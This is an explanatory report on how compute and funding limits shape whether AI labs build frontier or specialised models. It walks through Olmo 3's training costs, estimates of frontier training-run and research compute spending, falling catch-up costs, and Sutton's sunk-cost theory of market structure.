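# How compute and funding limits lead smaller AI labs to build specialised models

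## Frontier models, specialised models and the labs that build them

General-purpose AI models can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models, and very few companies make them. The data, staff and computing power needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Many other developers make specialised models, which they build or adapt for one task, field, language or type of data, such as simulating rainfall or legal work.

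The usual explanation for this division of labour is that developers who cannot afford to build a frontier model adapt someone else's model to do one thing well. That is plausible, but differences in customers, skills or preferences could each produce much the same pattern.

### From raw text to a finished product

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the data and code along with the model. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It is far from the frontier, but it went through the same broad stages as larger models.

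In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe building their training data from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, fragments and text in languages other than English left 38.8 billion documents. Most of those were copies of one another, and three rounds of removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team added academic papers, computer code and mathematical pages, and chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The final mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

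Pretraining came next. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning, because all of these improve its predictions. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 45 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips ran at roughly 41% of their theoretical peak speed, a share called utilisation.

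Two shorter stages followed. In the first, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model in two separate runs, each on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and merged the results. The model's average on a group of maths benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7, a large gain from a small amount of well-chosen data. The second stage taught the model to handle long documents, and the maths average fell back to about 61. Training that improves one ability can weaken another, which is a risk for anyone specialising a model.

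At this point Ai2 had a base model, a trained model that developers can use as the starting point for another. Base models are awkward to use directly. For example, a base model may follow a question with more questions, because text on the web often does.

Fine-tuning makes a base model more useful by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples to fine-tune the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Many of the answers came from other models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so this stage was also distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ai2 then used 200,000 pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better answer in each pair.

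The last training stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran tests on code. Separate checks covered instructions with precise requirements, and another model graded open-ended conversation. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so producing them took far more computing than learning from them. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after fine-tuning, 70.7% after training on the pairs and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Another three weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.1%.

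Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 56 days and the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That cost covers little more than the final training run, which produces the released model. Research compute is the broader total, which also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted the chip-hours behind the whole Olmo 3 family and found that 82% went on experiments, failed runs and other development work.

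Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and each request uses computing power. On its release page, Ai2 offers Olmo 3 as files to download, as a service that other software can call, and as a public chat demonstration. The chat demonstration is what most people would call a finished product. Commercial products usually add more to the model. The International AI Safety Report, for example, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

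### What counts as a frontier model

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in use, which differ mainly in whether they are based on what a model can do or how much computing went into it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. California's Senate Bill 53 instead sets a training threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Pretraining the larger version of Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ FLOPs, a hundredth of that threshold, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

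Regulators can easily apply a computing threshold, but it is a poor guide to which developers are ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that early thresholds were based on pretraining, while reinforcement learning and the computing used to run models have since become more important. Its definition of frontier AI includes general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests, which is generous given how much changes in a year. A stricter definition that includes only the most capable general-purpose models available at the time fits the economic question better, because those are the models smaller developers have to compete with. Under either definition, a model can lose its frontier status as newer models overtake it.

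Some definitions of frontier models include specialised models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts models at the limit of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains". This makes sense for a study of dangers, because a very good biology model may be dangerous whatever else it can do. But it would blur the distinction between frontier and specialised models, which a study of why labs specialise needs to keep clear.

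Access is separate from capability. An open-weight model is one whose parameters other people can download, run and adapt under a licence. Ai2 also publishes its training data, but most open-weight developers do not. Large companies release open-weight models too. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Meta launched a closed model called Muse Wonder and three days later published the weights of another model, with 816 billion parameters. Open weights let a developer with little money start from someone else's pretraining. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned Ai2's 7-billion-parameter base model for a study of creativity and did no pretraining of its own.

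### Small, fine-tuned and narrow

A model's size, training method and range of use are different properties, but people often use "small model", "fine-tuned model" and "specialised model" interchangeably. The three often occur together. In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) describe specialised models as usually the product of intensive extra training on smaller, cheaper ones. Treating the three properties as one causes a good deal of confusion about what poorly funded labs can do.

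A small model has few parameters, which makes it cheap to run, but it need not be specialised. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five base language models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They are tiny by current standards and are not specialised in any field. Ai2 released them so that researchers with modest computing could study how language models learn. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a specialised model of similar size, with 4 billion parameters, which Ai2 trained to do research by searching for sources.

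Nearly every model that the public uses has been fine-tuned, including the most general ones. The ordinary chat version of Olmo 3, for example, is both fine-tuned and general. A fine-tuned model can also be very large. Bridgewater, an investment firm, worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to tune a model on the judgement of its own investors. According to Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, they began with the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model. The resulting specialised model is more than seven times the size of the larger Olmo 3.

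Developers train other specialised models from scratch for a narrow field, without building on a general language model. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Its developer needed molecular data and a design suited to that data, and a chatbot's knowledge of English would have been little use. The International AI Safety Report classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks within biology, but it is still specialised in the ordinary sense because it is limited to one type of data.

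The economic argument applies differently to each of these three approaches. A lab that fine-tunes relies on another developer's pretraining and on that developer continuing to publish models. A lab that trains a narrow model from scratch pays for all of its training, though it often needs much less. A lab that builds a small general model has responded to a tight budget without specialising.

### Who is at the frontier, and who is not

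Five developers have the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that each had the equivalent of about 600,000 to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. In this report, "smaller lab" means any other model developer. The term refers only to computing power, so it includes Alibaba, the giant company that makes the Qwen models.

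Developers' rankings by computing power and by capability do not quite match. In October 2026, Patience described Muse Wonder as Meta's first model to join those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier, although Meta had already been among the five developers with the most computing power for some time. Patience did not include SpaceX in that frontier group.

Leading Chinese labs are an exception to the pattern, because they seem to compete globally despite having less computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Labs can also use chips they don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, but the figure is low enough to suggest a real shortage. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two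 Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) in principle counts globally competitive labs with fewer resources as frontier developers, and gives the leading Chinese labs as the example.

Other developers build general models, specialised models or both. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general language models. Harvey, a legal AI company, has tuned an open-weight model for legal work, and Cursor, which sells a programming tool, trains its own coding models, called Composer. Ai2 maintains Olmo, a general language model, and also makes models for scientific and environmental work, such as AstaBrief, which writes scientific reports with citations, and HiRO-ACE, which simulates rainfall in fine detail.

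### The claim and its rivals

Set out in steps, the argument that scarcity causes specialisation runs as follows:

1. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal, and the developer pays most of it before there is anything to sell.
2. Few firms can finance that.
3. Adapting an existing model costs far less.
4. So the other firms specialise.

GeekWire asked why Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, could not pursue the largest open models there. Hilf, explaining the board's position, called the cost of such research "extraordinary" and said the board had to weigh whether charitable money was best spent on keeping up. Hilf also pointed to the institute's applied work in climate, conservation and health. These remarks, from someone who had to make the decision, come close to the claim that funding limits lead smaller labs to specialise. But Hilf said in the same interview that Ai2 would continue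 with Olmo, which is a general model.

Olmo 3 also gives a first idea of how much computing adaptation takes. Morrison and colleagues report 1.12 million chip-hours for the base shared by the 32-billion-parameter versions, including an initial round of fine-tuning. Turning that base into the chat version took 7,128 more, about 157 times fewer. The reasoning version took 96,561, only about 12 times fewer. These figures cover only the final runs, and experiments used more than 91% of the computing in every stage after pretraining. Adaptation therefore takes less computing than building the base, but how much less depends heavily on the kind of adaptation and how many attempts it takes to get right.

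The last step is the weak point, because even if the first three are true, a lab without much money has options other than specialising. It can build a small general model, as Ai2 did with Olmicro, or look for cheaper ways to train a large one. It can also build products on other companies' models without training its own. A lack of money limits a lab's options, but something else may determine which of them it chooses.

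Customer demand is another possible reason for building specialised models, since buyers may only want a model that does their own work well and cheaply. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported that AI companies had turned to competing on cost and that usage was rising as a result. That is evidence of demand for cheap models, but these can still be general. Bridgewater is better evidence of demand for specialised models. It wanted a model trained on knowledge that no outside developer had, and was not a struggling AI lab looking for a niche. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor report that the resulting model beat frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost. A firm in that position might well want such a model however plentiful computing became.

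A shortage of know-how can also keep a lab from the frontier. If money and chips were enough, Meta would presumably have reached it sooner. A researcher who worked on Olmo wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the team had been "too slow to react to reasoning models", even though it had already been doing similar work. However, know-how is hard to separate from computing power, because a lab that cannot afford to run experiments cannot learn from them. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of reinforcement learning is underdeveloped, so they had to run many experiments to find settings that worked.

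Some labs may also specialise by choice, because they care about a particular problem. Google DeepMind has more computing power than almost anyone, so scarcity cannot explain why it built AlphaFold 3. The motive is harder to judge in poorer labs, because a founder who could never have raised the money for a frontier model may sincerely say they did not want one. A lab's behaviour after its budget grows is better evidence. The lab should start to build general models if shortage was what made it specialise. If it stays in its field, customers or preference probably mattered more.

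## What a frontier model costs to develop

Developing a frontier model costs far more than a smaller lab can afford, but the gap is hard to measure because developers rarely publish what they spend. The final training run is the easiest part to price. Its cost can be estimated from roughly how many operations it took, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them.

### Pricing a training run

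The formula is short:

cost = training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, the threshold in California's law, would take about 80 million chip-hours on H100s and cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes that each chip runs at 35% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, which gives about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. On the 1,024 chips that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, the run would last about nine years. Finishing it in three months would take about 37,000 chips.

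Olmo 3 also offers a rough check on the formula. Pretraining its larger version took about 10²⁴ FLOPs at 41% utilisation, which the formula converts to about 700,000 chip-hours. Ai2 used up to 1,024 chips for 45 days, or at most 1.1 million chip-hours. The formula gets the order of magnitude right but probably gives too low a figure, because it doesn't allow for interruptions.

If a lab publishes neither its utilisation nor its price, outsiders have to guess both. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) uses the same formula with prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, its main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, and its appendix gives 1% to 10%. These figures are low because chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating attempts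 than when learning from them. The table shows what the same 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost under different assumptions.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |
| 10% | 281 million | $420 million | $560 million | $840 million |
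| 5% | 562 million | $840 million | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

$160 million is therefore near the low end. At $2 an hour, a run that spent half its operations on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest on pretraining at 35%, would cost about $360 million, so two models with the same FLOP count can differ a good deal in cost. Lower-precision arithmetic can reduce the cost. For training in an 8-bit format, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would reduce the cost of the original example to about $105 million if utilisation did not fall.

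### The research behind the run

Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research compute with the cost of their final runs to find out what share the final runs accounted for. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate covering 2024. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their research compute spending in the listing documents.

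Those documents give only totals, not the cost of individual runs. Denain and Wu took the FLOPs used for each released model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had revealed too little, and converted them to dollars with the formula. They matched each spending period to the models released in a period one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing different values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP counts, to see how much the result varied.

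| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute implied by a $160 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.7 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $710 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $1.3 billion |

The last column applies each company's share to the worked example. It is only an illustration, because the shares cover everything a company released over about a year, and some of its experiments will have been for later models. Still, it suggests that a lab making one model of this size a year would need roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion of computing. At the example's prices, MiniMax's entire research compute budget would not have covered the final run, while Z.ai's would have covered it with $56 million left for all experiments, failed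 attempts and other models.

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. When Denain and Wu left out the Hailuo models, the company's share fell to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Even that is a lower bound, since the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only computing it bought from outside providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. For all three companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

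Final runs also made up only 18% of Olmo 3's chip-hours. In the earlier *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that developing a model took only 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, whereas Denain and Wu's shares imply 4.4 to 10.4 times the spending. Cottier and colleagues drew partly on GPT-3 and other early language models, and they counted the work on one model at a time. Labs may experiment more now, or the two studies may count different work as development.

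### Buying the chips and paying the staff

The formula uses hourly rental prices, but a lab that buys its own hardware needs much more money upfront. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million in energy and in the value the hardware lost during the run. Acquiring that hardware cost about $800 million.

The gap comes from how they spread the cost of the chips over time. They assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more computing for the money. The cost of a short run is then roughly the value of one chip times the number of chip-years times 0.32. The 80 million chip-hours in the 10²⁶ example are about 9,200 chip-years, so the run uses up the value of about 3,000 chips. But a lab that wants to finish in three months must first buy 37,000. It can use them for other work afterwards, but only if it can raise the money to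 buy them.

Renting hardware avoids the need to buy it but usually costs more per hour. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as their estimates for owned hardware. They warned that the cloud-based estimates probably overstate what large developers pay, since many own their chips or have private rental deals.

Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost including company shares, and 19% to 33% without them. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%. If the higher staff range still held, salaries and shares would add 40% to 95% to the cost of computing and energy, but it may not hold because computing budgets have grown enormously since those models came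 out.

### Rising costs and Anthropic's smaller runs

Cottier and colleagues also measured how fast costs had grown, using 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Extending that trend from GPT-4, they projected that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which they thought only the best-funded organisations could afford.

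A more recent projection, from Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (July 2026), starts higher, at about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026. One scenario assumes that each year's frontier run uses 2.5 times as much computing as the last, while the hardware cost of each operation falls by 25% a year. The cost of a run then grows almost 1.9-fold a year and reaches $18 billion in 2030. The other scenario assumes a lasting shortage of memory, which already makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. The hardware cost of each operation then falls by only 10% a year, and the 2030 run costs $38 billion. Both results depend almost entirely on the assumption that developers keep enlarging their runs at the same pace.

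Anthropic has since given reason to doubt that the runs were so large. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published data about the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

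At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, $1.5 billion would buy about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than nine times what most of these models used. This comparison slightly understates Anthropic's costs. According to McCandlish's clarification, relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, where each operation tends to cost more. Even so, a run below 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost less than $1 billion under most of the assumptions in the first table.

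The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of pretraining, and cut the estimate after the disclosure. Many cost figures for closed models start from a similar outside guess at the FLOPs, so they could also be wrong.

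Anthropic is still expensive to operate despite its smaller runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Epoch AI's Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total covers both research and serving customers. How a lab divides its computing between such uses therefore matters more than the size of any one run, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that division as one of three things the public should be able to track.

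### Why the same compute would not produce the same model

Anthropic's disclosure seems encouraging for smaller labs, because quite a few companies could pay for a model at or near the frontier if it takes about $160 million of computing. But they would also need to know how to use that computing.

Some of Kaplan's data show how much the training method affects a model's capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are loose because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores came from different test set-ups. They still show that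 reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability that a lab would not get by copying only the pretraining.

自由時報 noted that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one contributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

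A lab that has to find such methods itself needs compute to do so. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers and compute as two inputs that limit each other. In Ryan Greenblatt's version of this model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In Denain and Wu's comparison, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax. If the two labs had equally good staff and faced equal prices, MiniMax would progress at about a fifth of OpenAI's speed under Greenblatt's exponents, which is a severe handicap but much smaller than the difference in spending.

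The handicap may be worse for methods that only become worthwhile in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. By the cost formula, a test at the smaller scale costs about $160 and one at the larger scale about $16 million. A lab that could afford only the smaller test might see a 10% gain and reasonably drop the idea.

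Smaller labs don't have to rediscover everything, however. Denain and Wu note that methods spread through publications, rumours and distillation, among other routes. Knowing that something is possible can save a follower from exploring dead ends. If this saves much money, labs behind the frontier would be expected to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

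### The falling cost of catching up

The newest models have become more expensive over the long run, but matching an older model has become much cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed level of capability about sixfold a year. If that rate held, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOPs would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs a year later. At the example's prices, the cost of the final run would fall from $160 million to $27 million, and to about $4.5 million after another year.

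Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They assigned each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, choosing the values that best predicted 1,324 actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its score should approach 100% as its capability rises further above the difficulty. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

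A single overall score doesn't capture some differences between models. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the labs were aiming at different skills. A cheaper model that matches an older one overall may therefore be worse at the task a customer needs it for.

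The sixfold figure is disputed, partly because people use "algorithmic progress" to mean both the fall in computing needed to match an existing model and how far better methods push the frontier. Matching an existing model may well get easier faster, because a follower can distil the model it is chasing. Earlier work that covered only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023, found a gain of about threefold a year. Another analysis looked at the models that needed the least computing to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, including their later training, and found a gain of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the results.

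Critics objected that those higher figures were unstable. The rate at individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A wasteful first model can make its successors look unusually efficient. Excluding two suspected cases, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the 60-fold figure to 44-fold but left the 16-fold one unchanged. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks used, and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to inference, so a model that was cheap to train may be expensive to use. A threefold rate looks too low for followers today, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

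In Matsuoka's scenario, a lab takes an even cheaper route by starting from an open-weight base model and using reinforcement learning and distillation to bring it up to the level of the previous frontier. In this scenario, the work costs tens of millions of dollars today, about a fortieth of the cost of a frontier run, and the cost falls towards $5 million by 2030, when a frontier run would cost several thousand times as much. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, these figures exclude the cost of the base model, which another developer has already paid.

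The frontier also keeps advancing while smaller labs try to catch up. Ho and colleagues found that it moved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If costs fell sixfold a year, a lab that waited two years could pay about a thirty-sixth as much for its final training run, but its model would trail the leaders by about twice that gap.

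## How revenue, investment and chip supply limit who stays at the frontier

A lab that follows a year or two behind the leaders avoids most of the cost of a frontier model. The extra spending makes sense only if the newest model earns much more than an older one would, and the lab has to secure the money before it knows whether the model will do so.

### A cost that comes before the first sale

A lab spends the same amount on developing a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. It can recover that money only from the difference between what it charges for use and what the use costs to serve. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, a paper mostly about automation in service firms, give the condition for training a model in one line. In words, it is:

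(price per unit of use − cost of serving it) × expected lifetime use ≥ development cost

The calculation discounts revenue from later use, because money that arrives in three years is worth less than money now. It counts only training as a development cost, but in practice a lab also has to recover what it spends on experiments and salaries.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $5 to serve. The lab must sell 200 trillion tokens to recover the development cost before customers move on to something else.

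A yearly version is easier to apply to a lab that is always developing its next model. A lab with a gross margin of 50% keeps half its revenue after paying to serve customers. If it spends $1 billion a year on research compute, it needs $2 billion in yearly revenue to cover that compute, before salaries and other expenses. At a 30% margin, it needs about $3.3 billion.

Anthropic and Z.ai have both spent far more on research compute than their revenue could cover. In a breakdown based on company accounts and press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%. To cover that compute from gross profit, Anthropic would have needed about $10 billion of revenue, but it had $4.5 billion. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and earned $27 million, of which at least $9 million went on serving customers. It would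 have needed at least $275 million of revenue, about ten times what it earned.

Anthropic's revenue has since grown enough to cover its whole computing bill. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. These ratios are not gross margins, because the computing bill includes research as well as serving customers. The investors who paid for the earlier losses had to believe that revenue would catch up.

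Labs inside very large companies can run at a loss for longer, but few smaller labs have such a parent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as an existential threat to the search business in 2023. A model that loses money by itself may therefore still be worth building if it protects search. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 through a central budget that goes mainly to shared AI research.

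### The short life of a model

The "lifetime" in the entry condition is short. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. At that pace, a lab in that field has about half a year before customers can download an equally capable model.

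When a rival releases a better model, the price of the old one tends to fall, and the margin falls by a larger percentage than the price. In the example above, a cut from $10 to $8 reduces the margin from $5 to $3. The lab must then sell 333 trillion tokens to recover its $1 billion, two-thirds more than before. At a price of $5, it recovers nothing however much it sells. A rival may still cut its price to nearly $5, because it has already spent its development money and gains from any sale above the cost of serving the model.

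Price cuts have done modest damage to Anthropic so far. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5% of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue, and growth in usage far outweighed it. Serving costs also fall as chips and software improve, which restores some of the margin.

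PitchBook argues that customers stay longer than benchmark leads last, because switching is costly. That may be true in practice, but their contracts often don't require them to stay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

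A lab that skips a generation of models saves a year of research but then has to charge the lower prices of a lab behind the frontier. Model development is therefore more a recurring expense than a one-off investment, and raising enough money for one frontier model does not secure a lab's place at the frontier.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more leaders

The rapid growth of AI revenue need not make room for many more frontier labs. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in six countries, and extended the argument to research-heavy industries in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). A sunk cost is a cost that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. For Sutton, the important question was whether firms can win customers by choosing to incur more of these costs.

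First suppose they can't. In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend a total of S and N equal firms compete for it. Each earns S/N² before fixed costs, because an extra firm both takes a share of sales and pushes prices down. If entering costs a fixed amount F, firms keep arriving until S/N² = F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With an entry cost of $100 million, a $10 billion market has room for ten firms and a $1 trillion market has room for a hundred.

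Now let each firm choose F, with higher spending producing a better product that buyers will pay more for. Outspending the others wins more in a large market than in a small one, so budgets grow with the market. If doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by 2^γ, the number of firms that can break even satisfies

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

S no longer appears in the equation, so the number of firms, N, does not depend on the size of the market. If γ is 4, a value chosen for illustration, doubling quality costs sixteen times as much. N is then about 3.7, so the market supports three firms. Each spends about 7.4% of the market's total revenue on quality, which is $740 million when customers spend $10 billion and $74 billion when they spend $1 trillion. A firm that could spend only enough to lead the smaller market would be outspent a hundredfold in the larger one.

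Other firms can survive if they stay out of that contest. Some buyers won't pay for extra quality, and in several of the food industries Sutton studied, firms without advertised brands sold cheaply to caterers and to shops for their own-label products. Some industries are split into products that can't replace one another. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, spend heavily on research, but improving one type of meter wins few customers from another, so many companies share the industry. Similarly, in AI, a cheap model can be good enough for a routine task, and a better chatbot would not replace a model for molecules or rainfall.

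Recent growth fits this account fairly well. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By Patience's count, only Meta joined the frontier group that year, and it was not new to the field. However, one year is a short period to judge by, and the revenue may attract challengers that need longer to reach the frontier.

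AI also differs from Sutton's model in ways that help followers. Sutton assumes that firms keep the quality advantage they pay for, but AI labs lose some of theirs as methods leak and competitors distil their models. Open weights go further by letting other firms use a model without paying to develop it. This should leave more firms close behind the leaders than Sutton's model allows, which seems to be the case. It should also give the leaders less reason to spend, but there is little sign that it has.

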